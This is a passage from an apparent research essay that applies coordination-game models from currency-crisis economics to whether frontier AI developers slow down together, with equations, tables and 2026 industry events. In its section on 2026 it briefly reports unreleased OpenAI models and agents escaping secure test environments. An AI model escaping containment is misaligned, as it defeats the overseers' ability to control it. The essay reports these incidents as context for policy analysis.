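If two of three equal developers must slow, the limit is 0.67 whatever the errors. At a required share of 0.6, the equal developers therefore do at least as well as the leader and its followers. Both groups need two participants, but in the unequal group one must be the leader. At a required share of 0.7, the comparison reverses because all three equal developers must slow, which lowers their limit to 0.33, while the leader still needs only one follower.

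If the required share falls to 0.5, the leader can succeed alone. It gains 1 − t_L by slowing, regardless of what the others do, so it slows at any cost ratio below 1. The followers expect this and gain 1 − t_F each by slowing too. Racing is then no longer an equilibrium, and the errors don't affect the outcome. This result is less certain for the followers than for the leader, since a real follower might keep racing and let the leader slow alone.

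When the required share is above 0.75, all three have to slow, which they do when t_L + 2t_F is below 1, again regardless of the errors. The table gives the resulting critical required share θ*, assuming every developer has the same cost ratio.

| Cost ratio t | θ* with a leader and two followers | θ* with three equal developers |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.33 to 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
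| 0.50 to 0.67 | 0.75 or 0.50, depending on the errors | 0.67 |
| Above 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The leader makes coordination harder only when the cost ratio is between 0.50 and 0.67 and the errors are unfavourable. When costs are high, the leader helps because it can act without the others. When the cost ratio is between 0.33 and 0.50, the leader helps because it and one follower together bring three-quarters of the frontier into the slowdown, while two equal developers bring only two-thirds.

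### The five American developers

No real developer controls half of the frontier, but the same tests work for the five American companies with their shares of computing power as weights. On Epoch AI's central estimates for December 2025, any three of the five hold at least 60% of the total if SpaceXAI is not among them. A group of three that includes SpaceXAI reaches 60% only if the other two are OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

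Suppose that all five companies have the same cost ratio and that 60% must slow. Depending on the order in which they join, two or three of them join at or after the point of success. With the most favourable errors, the number is always three and each of the five companies is equally likely to be among them, so the limit is 3/5. With the least favourable errors, SpaceXAI always joins before that point and two of the other four join at or after it, each equally likely, so the limit is 2/4. The same method gives the limits for higher required shares.

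| Required share | Five companies: always slow below | Five companies: never slow above | Five equal developers: slow below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 70% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Unequal weights therefore have no consistent effect. When the required share is 60% or 80%, the actual companies do no better than equal ones and may do worse. At 70%, they do at least as well, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind can reach the required share with either Anthropic or Meta, while it would take four equal developers.

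These limits are sensitive to the estimates of computing power. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta together hold 70.5% of the total, so a small revision could put their combined share below 70%. The range of cost ratios in which the errors determine the outcome is only about 0.1 wide in each row, so the companies' ratios would have to be measured fairly accurately to tell whether they fall inside it.

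## One large developer among many small ones, all deciding at once

With five unequal companies, each required share needs its own calculation because different groups of companies can reach it. The problem is easier with one large developer and very many small ones sharing the rest of the frontier. Corsetti and colleagues solve this game for a large currency speculator like George Soros in the 1990s. They separate the effect of the large player's size from that of its knowledge.

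The large developer has weight λ, and the small ones have a combined weight of 1 − λ. They all have the same cost ratio t and decide at the same moment, with no prior view of θ. Each small developer observes xᵢ = θ + σεᵢ, as in the benchmark. The large developer observes y = θ + τη, where η is its error, drawn from a distribution G that is also symmetric around zero. The ratio r = σ/τ compares the sizes of the two errors. If r is 2, a small developer's error is typically twice as large as the large developer's.

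### Two critical states

Suppose the small developers slow when their signals are below x* and the large one slows when its signal is below y*. The slowdown now has two critical states. The lower one, θ₀, is the highest required share that the small developers can meet without the large one:

(1 − λ)F((x* − θ₀)/σ) = θ₀

The upper one, θ₁, is the highest required share that they can meet with its help:

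λ + (1 − λ)F((x* − θ₁)/σ) = θ₁

Whatever the large developer does, the slowdown succeeds below θ₀ and fails above θ₁. Between them, the large developer's choice decides the outcome.

This makes the large developer's problem simple. By slowing, it succeeds whenever θ is at or below θ₁, so at its cutoff it must give that event a probability of exactly t:

G((θ₁ − y*)/τ) = t

A small developer has to consider two ways of succeeding. Either θ is below θ₀, or θ is between the critical states and the large developer happens to slow. At the cutoff x*, the two probabilities must add up to t:

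F((θ₀ − x*)/σ) + ∫ G((y* − θ)/τ) · (1/σ) f((θ − x*)/σ) dθ = t

The integral runs from θ₀ to θ₁, and f is the density of a small developer's error. The term with G is the chance that the large developer's signal falls below y* when the true required share is θ.

These four equations determine the developers' signal cutoffs and the required shares they can meet. Suppose the large developer holds half of the frontier, with t = 0.4, normal errors, σ = 0.1 and τ = 0.2. The small developers then slow at signals below about 0.72, compared with 0.625 when there is no large developer. They can meet a required share of up to 0.49 by themselves and up to 0.73 with the large developer. The large developer slows at signals below 0.78. Its cutoff is above 0.73 because it is willing to slow with only 40% confidence.

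### Why there is only one equilibrium

If the small developers raised their cutoff by 0.1, more of them would slow at any θ, so both critical states would rise. They would rise by less than 0.1, because success at a higher θ requires more developers to slow. A developer at the new cutoff would therefore be less confident of success than one at the old cutoff. As the cutoff rises, the confidence of a developer at the cutoff falls steadily from near 1 to near 0, so it equals t at only one value of x*. That value determines θ₀ and θ₁, and θ₁ determines y*.

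This leaves open whether some more complicated strategy could also be an equilibrium. Corsetti and colleagues rule this out with the same rounds of deletion as in the benchmark, adding the large developer's best reply in each round. The upper and lower bounds on the small developers' cutoff can each converge only to an equilibrium cutoff, and there is only one, so they converge to the same value. Unlike earlier work on currency attacks, this proof doesn't rely on all the speculators being identical.

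### The effect of better information

When all the errors are tiny, x*, y* and θ₁ are almost equal. The large developer can almost always tell whether θ is below θ₁, and slows if so. The critical required share θ* is therefore the upper critical state, θ₁.

Its value follows from the benchmark's uniform belief. A small developer at its cutoff still holds that belief about turnout among the other small developers, but its belief about the large developer depends on r.

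Suppose first that the large developer is much better informed than the small ones, so r is very large. It then slows whenever its help is enough, and a small developer has no need to worry about its mistakes. The slowdown succeeds if the turnout among the small developers is at least (θ − λ)/(1 − λ), which has a probability of (1 − θ)/(1 − λ). Setting this equal to t gives

θ* = 1 − t + λt

If the large developer is much worse informed, r is close to 0. At its cutoff, it assigns probability t to θ being at or below θ*. Because its errors are symmetric, it slows with probability 1 − t when θ is exactly θ*. The small developers are trying to distinguish values of θ that are very close together. This probability is practically the same at all of those values, so the large developer's choice is like the toss of a weighted coin to them.

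If the small developers can't succeed without it, their chance of success at the cutoff is (1 − t)(1 − θ)/(1 − λ). Setting this equal to t gives

θ* = 1 − (1 − λ)t/(1 − t), when λ is above t

When λ is at most t, the small developers might also succeed alone, and the result is the same as with no large developer:

θ* = 1 − t, when λ is at most t

For example, with λ = 0.3 and t = 0.4, a small developer at its cutoff sees a 14% chance that the small developers will be enough and a 43% chance that they will need the large one, which slows 60% of the time. Its total confidence is 0.14 + 0.43 × 0.6, or about 0.40, which is the level it requires.

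The formulas for a badly informed large developer hold only if t is at most one half, a condition that Corsetti and colleagues omit. With t = 0.6 and λ = 0.7, the formula for λ above t would give θ* = 0.55. But a developer with 70% of the frontier can succeed alone whenever the required share is at most 0.7. Once its own error is tiny, it knows this and slows, and the small developers join it. So θ* cannot be below λ, and when t is above one half, θ* is the larger of 1 − t and λ.

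This table gives θ* for t = 0.4. The middle column solves the same equations for normal errors of equal size.

| Weight of the large developer (λ) | Large developer much worse informed | Equally well informed | Much better informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

Corsetti and colleagues prove that, for any given weight, θ* rises with r under all error distributions of the kind assumed here. If all required shares between 0 and 1 were equally likely beforehand, a well-informed developer with 30% of the frontier would raise the chance of a slowdown from 60% to 72%, while a badly informed one of the same size would leave it at 60%. The badly informed developer wants the slowdown just as much, but the others can't predict what it will do. They wouldn't need to predict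 this if it moved first and they could see its choice.

A large player can also represent a coalition. Corsetti and colleagues point out that small traders who pooled their money and information would act like a single large trader that knew much more than any outsider. Anthropic and Google DeepMind together hold about 45% of the five American companies' computing power. If they shared all their safety evidence and decided as one, and all other frontier developers were small, θ* would be about 0.78 at a cost ratio of 0.4. The other three companies are also large, so this is only a rough guide to what such an alliance could achieve.

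### The effect of size

In this limit, coordination is never harder with a large developer than among small developers alone. θ* rises with r, so it is lowest when the large developer is much worse informed than the small ones, and even then it is at least 1 − t.

Whether a larger leader is always better than a smaller one is less clear. Suppose the large developer takes over another 1% of the frontier from the small ones. At the critical required share, the large developer slows but some of the small ones don't, so the transfer directly adds to the slowdown. But the transfer also makes the small developers depend more on a decision they can't fully predict, so fewer of them slow. Corsetti and colleagues could not determine which effect is stronger when λ is small, and they allowed that a slightly larger leader might lower θ*.

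Takeda (2003), in *The Influence of Large Creditors on Creditor Coordination*, settles the question with a game about lending. One large creditor and many small ones decide whether to keep lending to a firm, which survives if enough of them do. Each creditor that keeps lending earns more if the firm survives than it would by seizing its collateral, and less if the firm fails. The equations are the same as in the developers' game, with the names changed, and Takeda concludes that a larger creditor always makes survival more likely. The printed proof makes a sign error by treating the small creditors' growing dependence on the large one as helping the firm survive, when it does the opposite. The conclusion is still correct, because the direct effect of the large creditor's size outweighs this dependence for every positive r. The two effects cancel only in the extreme case where r is 0 and λ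 is below t.

When everyone is equally well informed, though, a leader with 10% of the frontier raises θ* by only about half a percentage point. Increasing its weight from 30% to 50% raises θ* by about 10 points. A developer of modest size therefore has to know more than the others to change θ* much.

OpenAI has 28% of the five companies' computing power. With that weight and a cost ratio of 0.4, θ* would be 0.60 if OpenAI were much worse informed than the others, 0.65 if it were equally well informed and 0.71 if it were much better informed. Its share of all the world's AI computing power is only 10 to 15%, and with that weight θ* would be at most 0.66, even if OpenAI were much better informed. That share could grow, since Epoch AI expects that the top developers may capture a much larger part of the world's AI computing power within a few years.

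### When the errors are larger

When the errors are not tiny, the upper critical state θ₁ is still always above 1 − t, so success becomes possible at some required shares that small developers alone would never meet. But the lower critical state θ₀ can be below 1 − t, in which case the outcome also depends on the large developer at some required shares that small developers alone would certainly have met.

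In the earlier example, with λ = 0.5, t = 0.4, σ = 0.1 and τ = 0.2, the chance of success changes as follows.

| Required share | With small developers only | With a large developer holding half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.55 | 100% | 88% |
| 0.70 | 0% | 66% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 0% |

At a required share of 0.55, the large developer misjudges the danger and carries on about one time in eight, and the small developers hold too little of the frontier to succeed without it. When λ is above t, this always happens over some range of required shares, because the small developers can never supply more than 1 − λ. Whether the large developer helps overall then depends on which required shares are likely. If strong evidence of danger has already made θ fairly low, the large developer can do little to raise the chance of success and could lower it.

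Corsetti and colleagues also asked whether a large trader could make the small ones more hesitant. A referee had suggested that a badly informed one would, because its choice would match theirs less often and make coordination harder. They computed the small traders' cutoff for λ = 0.5 and equally precise signals, at cost ratios of 0.4 and 0.6. The cutoff was higher with the large trader than without it at every level of precision they plotted. They found no support for the referee's suggestion when they made the large trader's information worse, but they left the question open. When the small traders had very precise information, the differences were smaller than the simulation error.

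Their equations produce such a case when costs are high. Let t = 0.8, λ = 0.19 and σ = 0.01, with normal errors, and let the large developer's signal be so noisy that it slows about 20% of the time whatever the exact value of θ. Adding the large developer then lowers the small developers' cutoff from 0.1916 to about 0.1905. At a required share of 0.20, it lowers the proportion of small developers that slow from 20% to 17%. The referee was right in principle, but the effect is small even in a case chosen to show it.

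*Big elephants in small ponds* (Bannier, 2004) gives a more serious reason for doubt. In its model, a large trader's influence depends on what traders already believe about the economy. If they believe it is weak, a larger trader makes a crisis more likely, but a better-informed one makes it less likely. If they believe it is strong, both effects are reversed. A strong economy corresponds to weak evidence of danger from AI. In an industry that mostly doubts the danger, a larger leader could therefore reduce the chance of a slowdown, though better information would still increase it. These results also depend on a different assumption about how the central bank responds, so they don't contradict the formulas above, but they do make the formulas a poor guide where developers begin with strong shared opinions about the danger.

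### A leader that profits from racing

Everything so far assumes that the large developer wants the slowdown to succeed. Corsetti and colleagues make the corresponding assumption that their large trader gains when the currency falls, and they call it crucial to their result. An American pension fund with shares in the country would lose instead. It might still sell if it thought a collapse was likely enough, but it would prefer no attack. They expect a large player of this kind to make attacks less likely. Takeda similarly expects quite different results for a large creditor that could profit from the firm's bankruptcy.

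The same method shows how much a leading AI developer of this kind would matter. Suppose it earns more from continued racing than from a joint slowdown and carries on whatever its evidence shows. The small developers can then provide at most 1 − λ, and one at its cutoff expects success with probability 1 − θ/(1 − λ). Setting this equal to t gives

θ* = (1 − λ)(1 − t)

A larger leader now makes coordination harder. At a cost ratio of 0.4, a leader with 30% of the frontier lowers θ* from 0.60 to 0.42, and one with 50% lowers it to 0.30. These thresholds stay the same even if the leader would join once the slowdown was certain to succeed without it, as the pension fund might join a collapse, because its joining then would not change the outcome.

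A leader with a high cost ratio can still gain from a successful slowdown, unlike a leader that does better by racing. Suppose the leader's cost ratio t_L is 0.8, the small developers' ratio t_F is 0.4, and λ = 0.3. The leader would still gain a little from a successful slowdown. If it is much better informed than the others, θ* is 0.72, the same as if its cost ratio were 0.4. When there are very many small developers, the leader can predict almost exactly how many will join, so it almost never joins a slowdown that fails. With only two, its cost ratio matters because it can't be sure how many will join.

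If this reluctant leader is much worse informed, it needs 80% confidence and slows only 20% of the time at the critical required share. Then, as long as the small developers might succeed without it,

θ* = 1 − λt_L − (1 − λ)t_F

which is 0.48. That is well below the 0.60 that small developers would achieve by themselves. A reluctant leader can therefore help or hinder depending on what it knows, while one that always prefers racing can only hinder.

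It is hard to tell which description fits today's leading laboratories. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the laboratories' investors are betting on speed, and note that Anthropic is preparing to list its shares. Investors who expect rapid growth could make even a joint slowdown unprofitable for a company that privately thinks it wise. But the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI probably would not have called for slower progress if they expected to lose from a slowdown that everyone joined.

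Much of the pressure to race may come from the fear of slowing alone. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models laboratories that compete for a prize while each adds to a shared risk of catastrophe. In its main case, removing the competition for the prize closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a coordinated pace. The prize is unchanged if all the laboratories slow together. A leader in this position is like the large trader who wants the attack to succeed, even though it races when it expects the others to race. But a leader that expects to win the race and keep most of the prize may be more like the pension fund.

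A leader could also want the slowdown, but later. *The Role of Large Players in a Dynamic Currency Attack Game* (Li and Milne, 2007) models speculators who choose when to attack an overvalued currency. The small ones discover the problem one after another, while a large one knows exactly when it began. Attacking later brings a bigger gain, because the currency has further to fall, but anyone who attacks after the collapse gains nothing. If the large speculator mainly fears being late, it attacks early and the small ones do too. If it mainly wants the bigger gain, it waits, and the small ones wait longer. A leading laboratory that accepts the need to slow but earns more from every extra month of racing could delay the whole industry's slowdown in the same way.

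## A leading developer slows first and the others see it

In the games so far, each developer decides without seeing what the others have chosen. A large company could instead slow down publicly and let the rest respond. Corsetti and colleagues also solve this version of their model and find that a large player has much more influence when the others can see its move.

### Why the large developer goes first

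The game now has two periods. All developers receive their signals at the start, and each can slow in the first period, in the second or not at all. A developer that has slowed can't reverse that decision. Payoffs arrive at the end and don't depend on when a developer slowed. Before the second period, every developer sees who has slowed.

A small developer always does best to wait, because slowing early would influence no one and waiting lets it see what the large developer did. The large developer expects this, so it has nothing to gain from waiting, and by slowing early it can persuade small developers to join. If it slows at all, it therefore slows in the first period.

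The small developers now have two cutoffs. They slow at signals below x₁ if the large developer has slowed, and at signals below x₀ if it has carried on. Each cutoff has its own critical required share:

λ + (1 − λ)F((x₁ − θ₁)/σ) = θ₁

(1 − λ)F((x₀ − θ₀)/σ) = θ₀

A small developer at either cutoff must be indifferent, given both its own signal and the large developer's choice:

Pr(θ ≤ θ₁ | y ≤ y*, xᵢ = x₁) = t

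Pr(θ ≤ θ₀ | y > y*, xᵢ = x₀) = t

The large developer's own condition is the same as with hidden moves.

### What the others learn from the move

A visible move lets the small developers see what the large one has done and infer something about its evidence. The two extreme cases separate these effects.

If the large developer is much worse informed than the small ones, its choice adds almost nothing to what they know about θ. They learn only whether a share λ of the frontier has slowed. If it has, they have no doubt about the large developer's action and only need to estimate θ. Their problem is then the same as with a much better informed leader whose move is hidden, so

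θ₁ = 1 − t + λt

If the large developer has carried on, the small ones must meet the whole requirement themselves, as they must when a leader always prefers racing, so

θ₀ = (1 − λ)(1 − t)

If the large developer is much better informed, its errors are negligible compared with those of the small developers. When it slows, the small developers can be almost certain that θ is at or below θ₁ and that the slowdown will succeed, so they all join whatever their own signals, and θ₁ rises to 1. When it carries on, they can be almost certain that θ is above θ₁, so none of them slows, and θ₀ falls to 0. Neither value depends on the weight λ, so a developer with 1% of the frontier would have the same influence as one with 30%.

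This table gives the critical required shares for t = 0.4 and λ = 0.3. The middle row gives the solutions to the same equations for tiny, normally distributed errors of equal size.

| The large developer's information | Moves hidden | After it slows | After it carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much worse | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Equally good | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Much better | 0.72 | 1 | 0 |

The critical share is 0.60 when the leader is badly informed and its move is hidden. It rises to 0.72 if the others can see the move, and to 1 if the leader also has good evidence.

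A badly informed leader can also do harm by moving visibly. Suppose its error has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the small developers know θ almost exactly. At a required share of 0.50, they would certainly succeed if moves were hidden, but they succeed 91% of the time when moves are visible, because the leader sometimes misjudges the danger and its decision to carry on discourages them. At 0.70, making moves visible raises the chance of success from zero to 64%. If all required shares between 0 and 1 are equally likely, it raises the overall chance from 60% to about 67%.

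Corsetti and colleagues prove less here than they do for hidden moves. They show that only one equilibrium in cutoff strategies exists, but they don't rule out other kinds of equilibria.

### When a respected leader carries on

Suppose the required share is 0.3. The small developers hold 70% of the frontier, so they could easily succeed without the leader. But if they think the leader is much better informed and see it carry on, none of them slows.

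The leader doesn't need to be better informed. If its information is only as good as the others' and its cutoff is about 0.89, its decision to carry on shows that its signal was above 0.89. A small developer with a signal of 0.4 gives the two signals equal weight, so it concludes that the required share is at least 0.65 and expects the other small developers' signals to be around that level too. If 0.4 were their cutoff, it would therefore expect hardly any of them to slow. The same problem arises at any other cutoff between 0 and 0.89.

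In the model, the leader carries on only when its evidence of danger is weak, so followers who see it carry on are right to be discouraged from slowing. A real company, however, may carry on because of its investors or computing contracts, and followers who overlook this will mistake a commercial decision for a judgement about safety.

This effect is much weaker if the follower suspects even slightly that the leader would have carried on whatever it knew. Suppose a follower has a signal of 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.3, which gives only a 2% chance that the required share is above 1. A leader with almost perfect information then carries on. If the follower is certain that the leader acts only on its evidence, it concludes that the required share is above 1. If it thinks there is a 1% chance that the leader would have carried on regardless, it puts the probability at 70%. If it thinks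 that chance is 10%, it puts the probability at only 19%. A company with a reputation for caution therefore discourages others more by racing than a company that everyone expects to race.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a leading company can draw others towards safer practices more strongly, but that being ahead also speeds up the field. He attributes the leader's influence mostly to competition for staff. When recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, he writes, those companies become much more interested in it. In the model, this would lower a follower's cost ratio rather than change its beliefs.

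### The leader and two followers again

In the earlier example, the leader has half of the frontier, two followers have a quarter each, and the required share is 0.75. When moves are hidden, all three developers are certain to slow only if their common cost ratio is below 0.50.

If the leader slows first, either follower can then bring the total to 0.75 by itself, so each gains 1 − t_F by slowing, whatever the other does. The leader expects this, so it gains 1 − t_L by slowing. As the errors shrink, all three slow whenever every cost ratio is below 1, and the distribution of the errors no longer matters.

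At required shares above 0.75, both followers must join. Once the leader has slowed, they play the two-developer game and slow if their cost ratios add up to less than 1. The next table assumes equal cost ratios and a leader whose move reveals nothing about θ.

| Cost ratio t | θ* with hidden moves | θ* when the leader moves first |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.33 to 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
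| 0.50 to 0.67 | 0.75 or 0.50, depending on the errors | 0.75 |
| Above 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

If the followers also moved one after the other, even the value in the last row would rise to 1. The second follower would see that its own decision determined the outcome, and the first would expect the second to join.

The same method applies to the five American companies. Suppose Anthropic, with 19% of their computing power, slows first, and companies with 60% of it must slow. Any two of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta can supply the rest, and SpaceXAI's choice makes no difference. This leaves the game with three equal developers, two of which must slow, and its limit is 0.67. The following table gives the cost ratio below which the other companies slow. A range means the outcome depends on the errors.

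| Required share | Moves hidden | After Anthropic slows | After Anthropic carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.50–0.60 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.40–0.50 | 0.50–0.67 | 0.33 |
| 80% | 0.29–0.40 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

So a company doesn't have to be the largest for its first move to matter. These limits assume that the others learn nothing about the danger from Anthropic's choice, and that Anthropic sticks to it.

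### What the companies did in 2026

OpenAI slowed down before Amodei called for a slowdown. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported that the pause covered only part of the company's work.

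The following month, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. Frontier companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have, companies in democracies would coordinate on safety standards and the pace of progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which doesn't require it to slow down.

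The responses were mostly statements rather than actions. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, as Constantin reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026). He also said the shift towards safety would have a downside but would be worth it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis backed the call, but Rosenbacke and colleagues record no similar commitment from either.

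Later in September, OpenAI paused training again after its agents escaped another secure test environment. The improvements it made after the first incident were not enough, as Kahn explained in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). OpenAI paused both times because its own security had failed, so a rival could have seen the pauses as OpenAI fixing its own problems rather than as a reason to slow down too.

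Anthropic's decision in November is closer to the leader's move in the model. It postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January, and it may wait longer. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, lists the other changes:

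- Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its systems for detecting misuse improve.
- It is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, in addition to dozens who moved earlier.
- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research aimed at improving later ones.

Amodei also asked Congress for a law that would apply to every frontier company. He suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026). Anthropic's own trial is much shorter than the wait he wants for the industry.

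On the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay that calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people but also says it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, describes the essay's proposals for shared safety standards and mentions no new delay at OpenAI. The day before the essay appeared, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for the latest gains in its Gemini models. On 1 December, Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, was still asking whether any other company would follow.

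Two companies slowed part of their work in 2026, but there is no sign yet that one slowed because the other had. Only a few days have passed since Anthropic's delay, which is too short a time to judge the response. OpenAI and Anthropic together hold about 47% of the five companies' computing power, but if OpenAI had resumed training by the end of November, their slowdowns did not overlap and their shares should not be added together.

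### How well the model fits these events

In the model, the leader can't reverse its first move, whereas a real developer can resume training after a pause. OpenAI must have resumed at least some training between August and late September, since it had training to pause again. Suppose the followers in the game with one leader and two followers believe the leader will stick to its slowdown with probability q. At a required share of 0.75, they join only if t_F is below q. If q is 0.5, the visible move achieves no more than a hidden one would under the least favourable errors. Followers that can also resume would lose less by joining, which partly offsets this. Even a temporary pause is partly permanent, because Anthropic can't recover the six weeks.

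Corsetti and colleagues treat the time between their two periods as very short, just long enough for traders to see a move and respond. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A rival that waits that long can gain ground on the company that slowed, so followers have even more reason to wait than in the model, and the leader loses more by going first.

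That extra cost may be smaller than it seems. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to Nolan. This is weak evidence, since rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend and could have affected the price. If investors reward a short delay, other companies can afford to copy it. But they can then infer little about the danger from the first company's delay, because a company might delay at so little cost even if its evidence were weak.

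The model also has only one large player, and its argument for moving early depends on all the others being too small to influence anyone. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could each influence the other two, and each could learn by letting another go first. The model doesn't determine which of them would move, or whether all three would wait.

Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but not what it trains internally. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while seeing each other's progress. When the risk of disaster is intermediate, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so seeing each other's progress isn't enough to determine which one occurs. If each firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys a model, pacing is harder to sustain, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build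 a larger lead before its rival responds. Amodei presents the embedded evaluators as the main way to verify promises about pace, and writes that they have begun work at Anthropic, which makes Anthropic's delay easier to check than an announcement alone.

Publicly supporting a slowdown can affect other developers differently from actually slowing down. Grafenhofer and Kuhle (2021), in *Observing Actions in Global Games*, compare two kinds of visible behaviour. When early movers can't reverse their actions, observers learn about the true situation, and precise private information still leads to a single outcome. When the behaviour is non-binding, such as a test vote or a letter of intent, people watch a crowd form and can still join or leave before anyone has to commit. In the model, several outcomes are then possible if each person's estimate of how far turnout exceeds the requirement has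 a standard deviation below about 0.4. The endorsements of September 2026 resemble letters of intent. They may have made a joint slowdown easier to imagine, but the companies could still race without breaking any commitment.

Binding promises between developers would be stronger, but competition law makes them risky. In September, Amodei described some forms of coordination as legally challenging and wanted an antitrust waiver from the US government. The Associated Press reported that month that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that public support for slowing down by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. A company that slows by itself needs no agreement, so going first may be legally safer than negotiating. The second company to slow could be at greater legal risk, because plaintiffs might argue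 that it was accepting the first company's offer.

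## What unequal knowledge changes

Which developer knows more matters a lot in some of these games and not at all in others. It made no difference with two developers, or with three equal ones, even when two of the three knew far more than the third. Sákovics and Steiner prove the same for very many small investors with different costs, benefits and weights, whatever the distribution of their errors. But at a cost ratio of 0.4, when one developer holds 30% of the frontier and small ones hold the rest, θ* rises from 0.60 if the large developer is much worse informed than the others to 0.72 if it is much better informed.

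### One company or many small ones

Suppose first that small developers hold the whole frontier. Those with 30% of it have a cost ratio of 0.8, and the rest have a ratio of 0.4. When the required share is exactly θ*, the fraction of each group that slows is 1 minus the group's cost ratio. Less precise evidence spreads a group's signals more widely, but it also moves the group's cutoff, and the two effects cancel. So 20% of the first group slows and 60% of the second, which gives

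θ* = 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.48

however well informed either group is.

The reluctant leader described earlier is a single company with the same weight and cost ratio as the first group. If it replaces that group and is much worse informed than the small developers, θ* is still 0.48, because a company that slows 20% of the time is worth as much to the others as 20% of the group slowing every time. If it is much better informed, θ* rises to 0.72, because it can predict how many small developers will slow. Well-informed members of a group can predict the other group just as accurately, but they can't predict one another, so they still have a coordination problem.

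The advantage shrinks quickly if several companies share the 30%. In the next table, every developer has a cost ratio of 0.4. The companies that share the 30% are all much better informed than the small developers, but their errors are independent.

| Companies sharing the 30% | θ* |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.645 |
| 8 | 0.61 |
| Very many | 0.60 |

Two companies do as well as one because two companies with ratios below 0.5 always slow down together when they need each other. With m companies, the gain over 0.60 is less than 0.3/m.

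Precision can therefore change the outcome only if there are at least three players, they have unequal roles, and at least one of them is too large for its errors to average out. Players have unequal roles when it matters which of them slow, not only how many. Developers of equal weight reach the same outcome under any errors, even if their costs differ. Precision may not matter even when all three conditions hold. The leader with half of the frontier and its two followers meet them, but if their common cost ratio is below 0.50, they slow together however precise each developer's information is.

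### When developers already share an opinion

The rule assumes that private evidence is precise enough to outweigh the developers' prior beliefs. Bannier's model, described earlier, drops that assumption. In it, if developers believe the danger is real, a larger leader makes a slowdown more likely and a better-informed leader makes it less likely, but both effects reverse if developers doubt the danger.

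The effect of information looks odd at first, but the game with one large developer can reproduce it. Suppose the developers share a belief about θ before any private evidence arrives. The small ones then receive almost perfect evidence and can ignore the shared belief. The leader's evidence is less precise, so it still relies partly on that belief. As long as the small developers might succeed without the leader,

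θ* = (1 − λ)(1 − t) + λp

where p is the probability that the leader slows when the required share is θ*. With no shared belief, p is 1 − t and θ* is the benchmark. If the industry expects danger, a poorly informed leader goes along with this and p is high. If the industry doubts the danger, the same leader goes along with the doubt and p is low. Better evidence makes the leader less dependent on the common opinion, whichever way the opinion leans.

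The table shows the chance of a successful slowdown when the leader has 20% of the frontier and all cost ratios are 0.4. The shared belief is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Shared belief about θ | Small developers only | Leader's error 0.2 | Leader's error 0.1 | Leader better informed than the small developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around 0.4 (danger widely accepted) | 84% | 91% | 89% | 92% |
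| Around 0.8 (danger widely doubted) | 16% | 7% | 11% | 27% |

With an error of 0.2, the leader slows at the critical share 96% of the time in the first row and 13% of the time in the second. The first four columns of the table match the directions of Bannier's results. The last column differs in the first row, because a leader that knows more than everyone else can predict the small developers directly, without relying on the shared belief. So better information hurts only in an industry that accepts the danger, and only while the leader knows less than the other developers, and even then the loss is a few percentage points. In a doubtful industry, a poorly informed leader more than halves the chance of success.

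Public disclosure has a similar effect. Bannier and Heinemann, in *Optimal Transparency and Risk-Taking to Avoid Currency Crises*, advise a central bank to disclose information as precisely as possible when the market is pessimistic. The advice reverses for someone organising a slowdown, because they want the slowdown to succeed, whereas the central bank wants to prevent a currency attack. Precise public evidence of danger should help most when developers doubt the danger. If they already accept it, more precise evidence could give some of them a reason to carry on.

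Knowledge may also affect timing. In *The role of a large trader in a dynamic currency attack model*, a perfectly informed large trader speeds up the attack on an overvalued currency, but one with noisy information may delay it.

### When everyone reads the same evaluation

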